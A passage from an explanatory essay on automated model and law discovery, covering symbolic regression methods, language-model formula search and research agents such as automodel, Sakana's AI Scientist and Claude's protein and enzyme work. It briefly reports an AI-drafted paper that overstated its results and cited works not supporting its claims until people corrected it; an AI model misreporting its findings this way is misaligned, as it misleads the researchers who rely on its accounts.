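2. If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
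3. If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product.

A reader can follow the rules by hand using just the planetary data. Here *a* is a planet's distance from the Sun and P is its period.

| Planet | *a* | P | *a*/P | *a*²/P | *a*³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
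| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 0.324 | 3.087 | 0.999 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program calculates *a*/P. This ratio falls as the distance rises, so the program multiplies it by the distance and gets *a*²/P. That quantity rises while *a*/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets *a*³/P², which is constant to within about 0.2 percent. This is Kepler's third law, reached in three steps. But someone had to give the program the distances and periods and decide how much variation still counts as constant. These three rules would also miss a law as simple as P = *a* + √*a*, because they only multiply and divide.

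An exhaustive search has no such blind spot within its own language. Suppose that it may use ten symbols: the distance *a*, an adjustable constant, the four operations of arithmetic, and four functions (square root, logarithm, exponential and sine). Every formula longer than one symbol is either a function of a shorter formula or an operation that joins two shorter ones. The number of formulas with *n* symbols is therefore

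N(*n*) = 4 × N(*n* − 1) + 4 × Σ N(*i*) × N(*n* − 1 − *i*),

where N(1) = 2 and *i* runs from 1 to *n* − 2.

| Symbols | Number of formulas | Time to test them at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | under a second |
| 4 | 320 | under a second |
| 5 | 2,304 | under a second |
| 10 | 75 million | 75 seconds |
| 15 | 3.5 trillion | 41 days |
| 20 | 200 quadrillion | 6,200 years |

The search also needs a way to score formulas, and it can count bits using the earlier code for the planets. That code uses 5 bits per symbol, plus at least 4 bits per planet to correct the last digit of the period. A formula that predicts badly needs larger corrections, which take more bits.

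| Formula for the period | Symbols | Bits for the formula | Bits per correction | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 5 | 12 | 77 |
| *a* + *a* | 3 | 15 | 12 | 87 |
| *a* × *a* | 3 | 15 | 14 | 99 |
| *a* × √*a* | 4 | 20 | 4 | 44 |
| √(*a* × *a* × *a*) | 6 | 30 | 4 | 54 |

Of the 378 formulas of up to four symbols, Kepler's law has the lowest total. The search can stop there because any longer formula needs at least 25 bits to write and 24 bits for the corrections, a total of at least 49 bits. Few other methods can guarantee that no better formula exists in their language.

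The last row of the table is Kepler's law again in a longer form. Duplicates like this waste much of the search effort, and Bartlett and colleagues describe several methods for detecting them.

The score can weight symbols differently. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) sets the length of a formula's description to the negative logarithm of its prior probability, which is how plausible the formula was before anyone saw the data. The formula with the shortest total description is then also the most probable one given the data. If one formula was a thousand times as plausible as another beforehand, its own description is about 10 bits shorter. Choosing how to encode formulas therefore also means choosing which ones to expect.

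### Shortcuts for longer formulas

Genetic programming gives up the guarantee in order to search for longer formulas. It starts with a population of random formulas, scores them against the data, and makes new ones by altering the best and swapping parts between them. On the planetary data, for instance, *a* × *a* gives Saturn a period of 91 years, and √*a* gives it one of 3.1 years. Replacing one *a* in *a* × *a* with √*a* produces Kepler's law in a single swap. But both original formulas predict badly, so the program may well discard them before combining them.

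Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used this approach in 2009 to find conserved quantities, such as energy, in recordings of swinging pendulums. Their method became the program Eureqa. The most widely used successor, Miles Cranmer's PySR, evolves several populations of formulas in parallel and reports the best formula at each level of complexity. The user chooses which symbols the search may use and usually picks the final formula from the list.

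Sparse regression chooses terms from a fixed list instead of running an open-ended search. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced its best-known form, SINDy, in 2016 for systems that change over time.

1. Measure the variables and estimate how fast each one is changing.
2. Draw up a library of possible terms, such as *x*, *xy* and *x*².
3. Fit each rate of change as a weighted sum of all the terms.
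4. Set the small weights to zero, fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until nothing changes.

The Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, have three variables. A library of all products of these variables up to the fifth degree has 56 terms. Each of the three equations has one weight per term, which makes 168 weights, and only seven of them are nonzero in the true equations. An ordinary computer can fit all the weights almost instantly, but with 100 variables the same kind of library would have about 97 million terms.

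SINDy can't find a term that is missing from its library. If the library contained only whole powers of *a*, the method would return a polynomial for the planets instead of Kepler's law. Noise is also a problem, because the method needs rates of change. If a sensor records a position every hundredth of a second with a typical error of one millimetre, the speed calculated from two successive readings is off by about 14 centimetres a second.

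AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, breaks a problem into smaller ones. It begins with physical units. Suppose the inputs are a planet's distance from the Sun, *a*, in metres and the strength of the Sun's gravity, GM, in cubic metres per second squared. The only product of their powers that gives a time in seconds is √(*a*³/GM), which is Kepler's third law up to a constant factor. The units determine nearly the whole formula here, but only because someone supplied GM, which nobody had defined before Newton.

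When units are not enough, AI Feynman trains a neural network to approximate the unknown function and uses it to look for simplifying structure. This may reveal that the function is one formula in *x* multiplied by another in *y*, so the system can search for each part separately. There are about 22 quadrillion candidate formulas of 19 symbols in the ten-symbol language, and more with two variables. If the formula splits into two formulas of nine symbols joined by a multiplication sign, the system has to test at most 18 million candidates. Udrescu and Tegmark reported that AI Feynman recovered all 100 of the equations they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71. Equations in physics often split up like this, but it is much less clear that a useful model of a hospital's patients or a share price would.

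### What the searches find in real data

Settling an open question is a harder test for a search than recovering textbook equations, whose answers are already known. In 2023 Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira published an exhaustive search for the law of cosmic expansion, using measurements of old galaxies and exploding stars. They scored 5.2 million formulas by description length. About 40 gave a shorter description of the data than the Friedmann equation, the accepted law in standard cosmology.

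They also applied the method to the rotation of galaxies, where stars move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most physicists attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory called MOND changes the law of gravity instead. The search did not clearly favour MOND's formula. The researchers then generated artificial data from MOND, with realistic errors, and found that the search could not be expected to recover the formula even when it was true.

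In both cases the search covered every formula in its language up to a set length. The problem was the data, which were too noisy and spanned too narrow a range to single out one law. This is a serious limit on inferring laws from measurements, and faster computers would not remove it.

Short formulas have succeeded more clearly as replacements for slow simulations. According to Bartlett and colleagues, one speaker at a Royal Society meeting in 2025 showed that formulas for the distribution of matter in the universe were far more effective than the neural networks then in use. Bartlett and colleagues are cautious about the prospect of finding new fundamental laws, partly because physicists may already have found many of the fundamental laws. They expect more from systems such as plasmas, superconductors and alloys, where scientists know the underlying physics but can't derive the large-scale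 behaviour from it.

### Language models as formula writers

Since about 2024, researchers have used language models to propose the formulas. In LLM-SR, the model reads a description of the problem and writes a formula with blanks for the constants. A standard numerical method fills in the constants, and the system gives the model its best attempts so far before it writes another. The obvious danger is that the model just reproduces a formula from its training data.

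The LLM-SRBench benchmark is designed to prevent this. One part, LSR-Transform, takes 111 known equations and solves them for an unusual variable. Kepler's law, for example, might become a formula for the distance in terms of the period. Another part, LSR-Synth, adds invented terms to standard equations in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The best official result on LSR-Transform is 31.53 percent of the equations recovered exactly.

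*Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model analyse the data before it proposes a formula. For the planets, the model could write code to take the logarithms of distance and period. The plot of log period against log distance is a straight line with a slope of 1.500 from Mercury to Saturn, which leads to P = *a*^1.5.

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on a physics formula, with all the variable names replaced by neutral symbols so that the model could not recognise it. Given 12 raw data points, the model made little progress in 100 rounds. When it also received summary statistics, including how well the logarithms matched, it reduced the error to about 10⁻¹³ of the variance in the data. This is good evidence that such a system can use data as well as memory, although it comes from only one formula of a simple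 type.

The broader results are mixed. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the language model, the extra analysis lowered the average error on 17 LSR-Transform tasks from 23% to 6.7% of the variance. On 16 LSR-Synth tasks, it lowered the average from 7.1% to 3.6% but raised the average for the three biology tasks among them. The best LSR-Synth average, 0.8%, came from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. With three to five tasks per field, one bad formula can dominate an average, so these figures do not establish that stronger models find better formulas.

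*AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more of a scientist's work. One agent proposes an equation, writes code and tests it, and another reruns the main calculations and scores the result. The system saves the whole record, including failed attempts, as a node in a tree. Later attempts on the same branch can read this record, while ideas on other branches develop independently.

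A controller decides whether to continue a promising branch or start a new one. A node that has had *n* attempts can have at most about *k* × *n*^β branches, where β is less than 1. If *k* is 2 and β is 0.5, the limit is about 10 branches after 25 attempts and 20 after 100, so most of the later effort goes into ideas that already look good. A separate process runs established programs such as PySR on the same data.

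Zhang and colleagues report nine problems, and AutoSR recovered the exact equation in all of them. Six came from LSR-Transform. The other three, which none of 12 earlier systems had solved, came from a set of 28 problems in cosmology and astroparticle physics. One of the three was a rapidly oscillating gravitational-wave signal. The best earlier formula for it had a mean squared error of 0.11, while AutoSR's had about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ after 33 minutes of the successful proposer's time.

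These are impressive solutions to hard problems, but they don't establish a success rate, because Zhang and colleagues chose the nine problems for their difficulty and report one successful run for each. They also can't rule out that the model remembered relevant science. An error as small as 10⁻³⁰ is possible only with noise-free data, so in that respect the test was easier than the one on galaxies, where the exhaustive search failed.

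### From formulas to programs

A formula is a poor way to express a rule such as "if the ball hits the paddle, it turns back". Programs can contain conditions, loops and memory, so they can describe games, machines and other systems whose behaviour depends on events. But the space of programs to search is much larger than the space of formulas.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system without a neural network that uses evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress each ARC-AGI puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public puzzles in the second version of the benchmark, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it reached 31.53 percent on the competition's leaderboard. Language-model agents have scored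 far higher. AlexNot's strength is its low cost, which supports Chollet's point about efficiency better than his doubts about what language models can do. AlexNot also starts with pattern detectors that reflect basic human knowledge. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

Other researchers use language models to write world models, which are representations of how a system works that can predict its behaviour in new situations. PoE-World, which Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues at Cornell introduced in 2025, learned models of the video games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations. Piriyakulkij said in an interview with Ndea that it combines many small programs instead of learning one large one.

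Each program predicts one aspect of what will happen next and has a weight that the system learns from the data. The combined probability of an outcome is proportional to the product of the programs' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose a general program gives a ball an 80 percent chance of continuing to the right, while a program for collisions gives it 10 percent. If their weights are 1 and 2, the scores are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for right and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for left, which makes the combined chance of the ball going left 95 percent. When something new appears, the system can add a program without rewriting the others.

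OneLife, by Zaid Khan and colleagues (2025), learns from a single episode of play in a survival game with chance events, without rewards or instructions. Each of its programs has a condition for when it applies, so an observation affects only the relevant programs. OneLife outperformed a strong baseline in 16 of 23 test scenarios.

Both systems learn from very little experience, but they start with a big advantage. PoE-World receives a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw screen, and OneLife learns from a game that was rebuilt to provide a structured description of everything in it. The language models that write the code also already contain a lot of knowledge about games. In a laboratory or a hospital, deciding what the objects and variables are can be most of the scientific work. People can at least read the resulting programs, which is why Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety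 researcher, wants to build an entire world model in readable form.

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) takes a step towards removing the hand-made vocabulary. Its system learns its own basic operations and uses description length to decide how many of them to combine. After each step *k*, it multiplies the prediction error by λ^*k*, where λ is above 1, and it keeps the program with the lowest result. If λ is 1.1 and the errors after two, three and four steps are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.29, the penalised values are 0.61, 0.40 and 0.42. The system keeps the three-step program because the fourth step reduces the error too little to offset the added penalty. However, the operations are part of a neural network, so a person may not be able to read even a short program built from them.

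### Whether guided search can scale

The main objection to explicit search is the amount of computation it needs. Chollet himself writes of a "combinatorial explosion" that limits program synthesis to very short programs. In the ten-symbol language, each extra symbol eventually multiplies the number of formulas by about 9.7. With ten input variables instead of one, the factor rises to about 17. Bartlett and colleagues accept that problems with many variables remain difficult, and suggest that neural networks may be the better choice when many variables interact and only accuracy matters.

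A smaller language makes the search faster but may exclude the answer. If the planetary search had no square root, it could still find Kepler's law in the form of the exponential of 1.5 × log *a*. That formula would take five symbols and a 16-bit constant, or 41 bits instead of 20. If the language also had no logarithm, none of its formulas would equal the law. Bartlett and colleagues therefore recommend that people who know the subject choose the symbols. That is sensible for a physicist with a data set, but a general model finder would have to make the choice itself in every field.

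Chollet proposes to limit the combinatorial explosion by having a neural network guide the search. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a system that works like a programmer with a growing library of code. The network suggests which pieces to try, the search assembles them into an exact program, and any useful new piece goes into the library. Chollet argues that although each program is discrete, the space of useful programs may be smooth enough for a network to learn roughly where to look.

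If a guide gave each correct symbol of a 20-symbol formula a probability of one half, it would need about a million attempts on average to find the formula, compared with the 200 quadrillion formulas in the full list. At 10 percent per symbol, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts, 500 times the number of formulas. The guide has to average about 14 percent per symbol to match a blind search.

A network trained on existing science should easily beat that figure on formulas like those scientists have already written, and AutoSR's results suggest that it can. On a formula with an unfamiliar structure, the same training could make the search slower than a random one. AutoSR's separate branches and its use of PySR offer some protection, because they keep part of the search away from the ideas the model proposes most often.

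Guided search also makes Chollet's approach more like the one he criticises. Coding agents built on language models already write programs, run them and revise them based on the results. He would store knowledge in a library of exact, reusable programs, whereas most of these agents' knowledge is in the network's parameters. Until Ndea publishes results, we cannot tell whether his approach needs less data and computation in practice.

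## The case for research agents built on language models

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Japanese company Sakana AI are pursuing a different route to automated discovery. They take a language model that was trained on much of the scientific literature and can write code, and give it tools for running experiments. This produces a research agent, which can plan and carry out several steps of research by itself. Finding a model that fits a set of data is only one of the tasks it can do, and it can run a program like PySR to do it.

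The main argument for research agents is that fitting data is a small part of science. A formula search can't begin until someone has chosen a question, collected data and picked the variables. An agent can at least attempt these steps in any field covered by its language model's training data. Google DeepMind adds that researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute, and that problems in areas such as drug discovery and climate modelling are becoming too complex for human teams to tackle quickly.

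According to R&D World, Zubair Jandali, who is in charge of bringing Anthropic's products to healthcare and life-science customers, said that the company's language model, Claude, can "run the work" of life-science research instead of just helping with it. He expects agents to change how biologists work, as they have already changed how programmers work, because the scientific method, like programming, is a loop.

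### The research loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides machine-learning research into seven steps, from having an idea to writing the report. The core of the process is a loop of five steps: question, hypothesis, experiment, analysis and revision. A small chemistry task in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) went through all five.

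1. *Question.* A laboratory had measured a compound by NMR spectroscopy, which shows the hydrogen atoms in a molecule as peaks on a graph. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the raw file and asked it to process the data and pick out the peaks.
2. *Hypothesis.* Claude found 18 peaks and suggested that four broad ones came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen.
3. *Experiment.* Claude proposed adding heavy water to the sample, which would replace those hydrogen atoms and make their peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already run this test independently, so the researchers gave Claude the second file.
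4. *Analysis.* Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared. It then checked its own work and found that only two had.
5. *Revision.* Claude corrected its conclusion, which now agreed with that of the laboratory's operator.

The fourth step shows why agents need to check their own work. If each of the five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole loop succeeds only 59 percent of the time. A check that caught half the errors would raise this to 77 percent.

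In larger projects, one agent usually directs several others. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a director agent tests one hypothesis at a time by sending other agents requests to run code, analyse data, review the literature or consult specialised databases. A scientist can choose each hypothesis or let the system choose.

### Evolving programs

A simpler method uses only part of the loop. A language model rewrites a program, a scorer runs the new version, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in December 2023, used this method on an old problem in mathematics.

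The problem is to find how many points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, so the grid has 6,561 points. Its lines wrap around at the edges. The largest known set had 496 points.

FunSearch used the language model to write a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than to choose the points directly. A fixed program, written by people, then went through the points in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The function's score was the size of the resulting set. After many rounds of rewriting, one of the functions produced a set of 512 points.

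This works because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A set of 512 points contains 130,816 pairs, and each pair has exactly one point that would complete its line. A computer can test them all almost instantly, so the language model can write thousands of useless functions, and each takes only the time needed to generate and run it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can rewrite whole programs instead of a single function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

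In both cases people supplied the problem, the scorer and a starting program. State of AI, a site run by investors, likewise says that such results are real and a machine can verify them, but that people chose the problem and decided that the answer mattered. Evolving a program also requires a score that a computer can calculate quickly, and no such score exists for whether a question is worth asking.

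A method that searches for programs with better scores becomes a model-finding system if the programs are models of data and the score is their prediction error or description length.

### automodel and its five case studies

*AUTOMODEL* (Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues, 2026) describes automodel, one of the existing systems closest to a general model finder. It is a set of written instructions and templates for an ordinary coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It doesn't fix the type of model in advance, so the agent can look for a formula or change an equation inside a simulator. In principle, it could also redesign a neural network, but the case studies did not try this.

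The instructions have four phases.

1. *Setup.* The researcher and the agent agree on what the model should predict, which changes are allowed, how to score a model and what the final test will be.
2. *Baseline.* The agent fits an existing or simple model and checks that the scoring works.
3. *Search.* A coordinating agent starts several sub-agents and gives each a different direction to explore. Each sub-agent changes the structure of the model, refits its constants and records the score, several times in a row. The coordinating agent then rescores the best candidates, assigns new directions and starts another round.
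4. *Final test.* The researcher and the agent test the chosen model on data or conditions that played no part in the search.

The first case study looked for a formula for how common galaxies of different masses are. Desmond had helped to run an exhaustive search on the same problem, which could handle formulas of up to about ten operators. The best formulas that astronomers had devised by hand contained more than 20. With *x* for the mass of a galaxy's stars and the other letters for constants, one formula from the exhaustive search was

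(*a* + *b*^(*x*^*c*))^*d*.

automodel started with formulas like this one and the astronomers' own. It ran three rounds with four sub-agents, each of which made four changes, so it planned only 48 changes in all. Its best formula was

*x*^*e* × (*a* + *b*^(*x*^*c*) + *f* × *g*^*x*)^*d*.

The new factor at the front corrects the predictions for light galaxies, and the new term in the brackets corrects them for heavy ones. The formula has 19 operators, compared with 23 in the best published formula. It shortens the description of the data by about 53 bits on one version of the survey and 23 on the other, though refitting the published formula with the same software would reduce the first figure to about 32. Both versions cover the same galaxies, so they are a weaker test than a new survey would be.

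| Case study | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy masses | Published formulas and the results of an exhaustive search | A formula with 19 operators instead of 23 and a shorter description of the data |
| Heart and circulation | A standard simulator, with data from four patients | Error for the held-out patient fell from 5.21 to 4.84 percent |
| Wheat yield and nitrogen | An S-shaped curve, for two fields in Montana | Average error 4.2 and 9.7 times smaller than a specialised formula finder's, with no held-out data |
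| Tyre forces | The industry's usual formula | Error at an untested load 6.3 percent lower |
| Traffic flow | Five standard models, with data from one motorway | Lower error for four of the five models, by 2.5 to 23 percent |

Most of these gains are modest, and the evidence for some is weaker than it looks. The heart simulator has 14 adjustable parameters for each patient but only six measurements to fit them to, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence for a new equation. In the tyre study, the new formula could shift its curve horizontally and vertically, but the researchers did not allow the usual formula to. The wheat curves came from a neural network's predictions instead of direct measurements, and automodel's formulas for them needed up to eight constants, compared with five for the specialised system's. In the traffic study, the best corrected model's error was only 2.5 percent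 lower than the best standard model's.

The breadth of the results is more impressive than their size. The same instructions worked in five unrelated fields, with coding agents from two companies, and each time produced a model that a specialist could read. A symbolic regression program would have needed a new set of symbols for each field, and most such programs can't edit a heart simulator.

People still did a lot of the work. In every study, a specialist supplied the data and the permitted changes, set the standard of success and checked the outcome. In the heart study, the agent proposed a change that passed an automatic test, but a researcher checking it found that the new coefficient only duplicated the effect of an existing parameter.

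Virgolin and colleagues also tested how much the instructions contributed. They gave the galaxy problem to three fresh sessions of the same agent, with the same data and scorer but only a general request to improve the model. Each session stopped after 40 to 65 minutes and used less than half of its text allowance. Only one found a new, physically sensible formula that beat the published one on both versions of the data, and its margins were much smaller. Virgolin and colleagues think the instructions helped mainly by keeping the agent searching, though three sessions on one problem are too few to be sure. If they are right, the language model already contained the necessary knowledge, and much of the method's benefit came from making the agent search longer.

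### From experiments to finished papers

Sakana AI has tried to automate the entire research project. Its AI Scientist, released in 2024, proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments, wrote up the results and reviewed its own manuscript. People supplied starting code for each topic. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the system ran few experiments, sometimes implemented its ideas incorrectly and produced papers with visual errors. Its creators recommended treating its results as hints for follow-up work.

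The second version, in 2025, no longer needed code for each topic and explored several branches of experiments at once. Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and reviewers accepted one. The project's 2026 paper in *Nature* also tested the automated reviewer against real conference decisions, including decisions on papers published after the reviewer's training data ended.

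In October 2026 Sakana AI introduced a successor. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents search short-sightedly and have a limited "ideation radius", meaning their ideas stay close to where they started. Such agents often use hill climbing, which means they keep any change that raises the score and discard the rest. Suppose a well-tuned design scores 50, while a new design scores 40 at first but would reach 90 after ten improvements. A hill climber rejects the new design immediately. Lange and colleagues warn that agents can end up only adjusting the settings of an existing method.

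*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) reports the same tendency in research on four-legged robots. Its explanation is that an agent cannot tell from a score which direction to explore or when to abandon one. The project therefore added a component that stores one researcher's judgements about research directions, and the agent consults it before each such decision.

The Agentic Scientist uses a different remedy. Several workers explore in parallel, each with two agents. One agent reads the results so far and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of requirements, but cannot run anything. The other carries out the plan and must show that it met the requirements. The workers share their conclusions after each cycle, and the system can periodically clear its memory so that old results don't bias new ideas. When the search ends, other agents remove each new feature in turn to measure how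 much it contributed.

One of its autonomous projects began with a published method that converts a document into small adjustments to a language model's parameters, so the model can answer questions without rereading the text. The method splits long documents into chunks, and facts from different chunks can interfere. In the test, the model had to retrieve a requested number from a long text containing up to four hidden numbers. People supplied the original paper, its code and the test.

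Over 40 cycles with Claude, the system tried redesigning the network and changing how it learned, but accuracy stayed at or below 51.7 percent. Using the question to choose which chunk's adjustments to apply raised accuracy to 90.8 percent, and two smaller changes raised it to 98 percent. The system had identified choosing the right chunk, rather than the network's capacity, as the problem. This went beyond adjusting settings, but the test is artificial and the idea may not help with real documents. The same procedure never reached 50 percent with a DeepSeek model in place of Claude, so the result depended heavily on the language model.

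Sakana AI also used a development version to help write a paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The researchers chose the benchmarks and the topic, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how to adjust each parameter. They also wrote the requirements, one of which prohibited the system from secretly using backpropagation. The system extended the method from two categories to many and reached 96.7 percent accuracy on handwritten digits.

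Before submission, the researchers inserted 664 words (about 18 percent of the manuscript) and deleted 405 (about 11 percent). Some edits corrected serious faults. The draft had claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one when the two performed about equally. It had also cited works that did not support its claims and left out the original work on the method, which survives only on an archived web page. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk.

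An automated reviewer would be a poor replacement for this checking. Across 70 autonomous projects, Lange and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between how well a method performed and how highly an AI reviewer rated the paper about it, so performance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. The reviewer also judges only the paper's text, so Lange and colleagues do not treat its score as evidence that the science is correct.

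### Results from the laboratory

Biology is a harder test for research agents because a computer usually can't check the answer. A person or a machine has to do the experiment.

Ross King of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built the first robot scientist, Adam, and later a second, Eve, for drug discovery. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, reports that King's team has now added language models and automated reasoning to Eve and used it to study brewer's yeast. The researchers gave the system data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. The system then identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and revised its hypotheses.

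This is closed-loop discovery, which earlier systems could do only in narrow areas or in simulation. Wik's article gives no figures for how many hypotheses the system tested or confirmed, so it is better evidence that the loop works than that the loop is productive. King says that people remain essential for setting priorities and working out what a result means for biology.

Many modern drugs work by binding tightly to a target protein. In Anthropic's protein campaign, from August 2026, Claude designed small proteins to do this for 15 targets, and two outside companies made and tested them. Claude succeeded on 14 of the targets. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical campaigns.

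| Version of Claude | Method | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6 percent |
| Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7 percent |
| Mythos Preview | A separate 24-hour session for each target | 35.1 percent |

The success rate per design is more informative than the 14 out of 15, because even if each design had only an independent 10 percent chance of binding, a batch of 30 would contain at least one binder 96 percent of the time. Claude's actual success rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent depending on the target. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface that is hard to grip, was confirmed to bind. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40 percent of Mythos Preview's designs worked in the single-target sessions, compared with 3.7 percent of the entries in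 an earlier competition.

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude no scientific guidance after the sessions began, but they had given it a great deal beforehand. They chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design. They also supplied papers, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time for each multi-target session, equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously for two days. To predict the structures, Claude relied on publicly available programs that specialists had built for protein design. It ran these programs in different combinations and selected the best candidates, which usually takes an expert weeks. Supporters of research agents envisage this arrangement, in which a general system operates specialised model-based tools.

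A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude had found something without being given a specific target. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues were looking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search genetic databases with programs that look for features specified in advance, so the programs miss anything unexpected. An expert reading the data can notice oddities, but the databases hold billions of sequences.

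*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began when researchers gave Claude one instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

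The most interesting report came from a side task in which an agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before sending its report, it counted the repeats and searched known systems and published papers for similar patterns. The pattern resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that led to a widely used gene-editing tool.

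Anthropic's scientists then showed in laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one bacteriophage, these made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

### The dispute over credit

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery and says the scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) calls the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own. Some biologists disagree, for several reasons.

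The biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, adds that Harrington wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

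Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had already found the pattern. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with it. Anthropic denies this, but he has stopped using Claude.

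Even if Mestre's team found the pattern first, Claude could have found it independently, just as human scientists often rediscover each other's results. But if Mestre's conversations had reached the model, the finding would be closer to recall. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence against recall. In the session transcripts, the agent examines the DNA directly, and the researchers linked its recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports their account of how the agent noticed the pattern, but it can't completely rule out that earlier exposure made the pattern seem worth reporting.

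MIT Technology Review's article criticises how AI companies frame such results. Reducing 200,000 candidates to a handful is legitimate scientific work, and a general-purpose model's ability to do it is notable. But the companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, so the results can only be judged a breakthrough or a failure. Experts still do not agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI, as RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) anticipated.

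In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins doubts that an AI working by itself can make discoveries at the frontier of science. He discusses Bacon, the program that rediscovered Kepler's third law. Bacon received clean data that already fitted the law, whereas Kepler had to work out what was data and what was noise. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as games, mathematics and protein folding, where people have already settled what counts as data. He thinks frontier science also requires belonging to a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw.

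The enzyme search is a partial answer to Collins. Nobody told the agent to look for repeats, and it decided on its own that they were signal rather than noise. But biologists had assembled the database it read and defined the categories, and people decided that its report deserved an experiment. In the other systems, too, people chose the goal or the field of study, and usually the test of success.

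What the agents produced matters more to the argument about general model finding than who gets the credit. The formulas from automodel predict measurements, so a researcher can test them on a new set of galaxies or a new tyre. The enzyme agents found a regularity but no model of it, and they cannot yet predict how deleting the repeats would affect the virus.

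## Whether accurate prediction leads to the underlying law

An astronomer can use Kepler's laws to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravitation yields the same orbits and also applies to moons, tides and cannonballs. The case for a general model-finding system depends on the assumption that searching for better predictions would lead to laws like Newton's. Sceptics reply that a system can predict almost perfectly without finding the law, and that science also needs new questions, variables and principles, which a data set does not supply.

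### From equations back to prediction

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three categories.

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | The transistor | Predictions of protein structures and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
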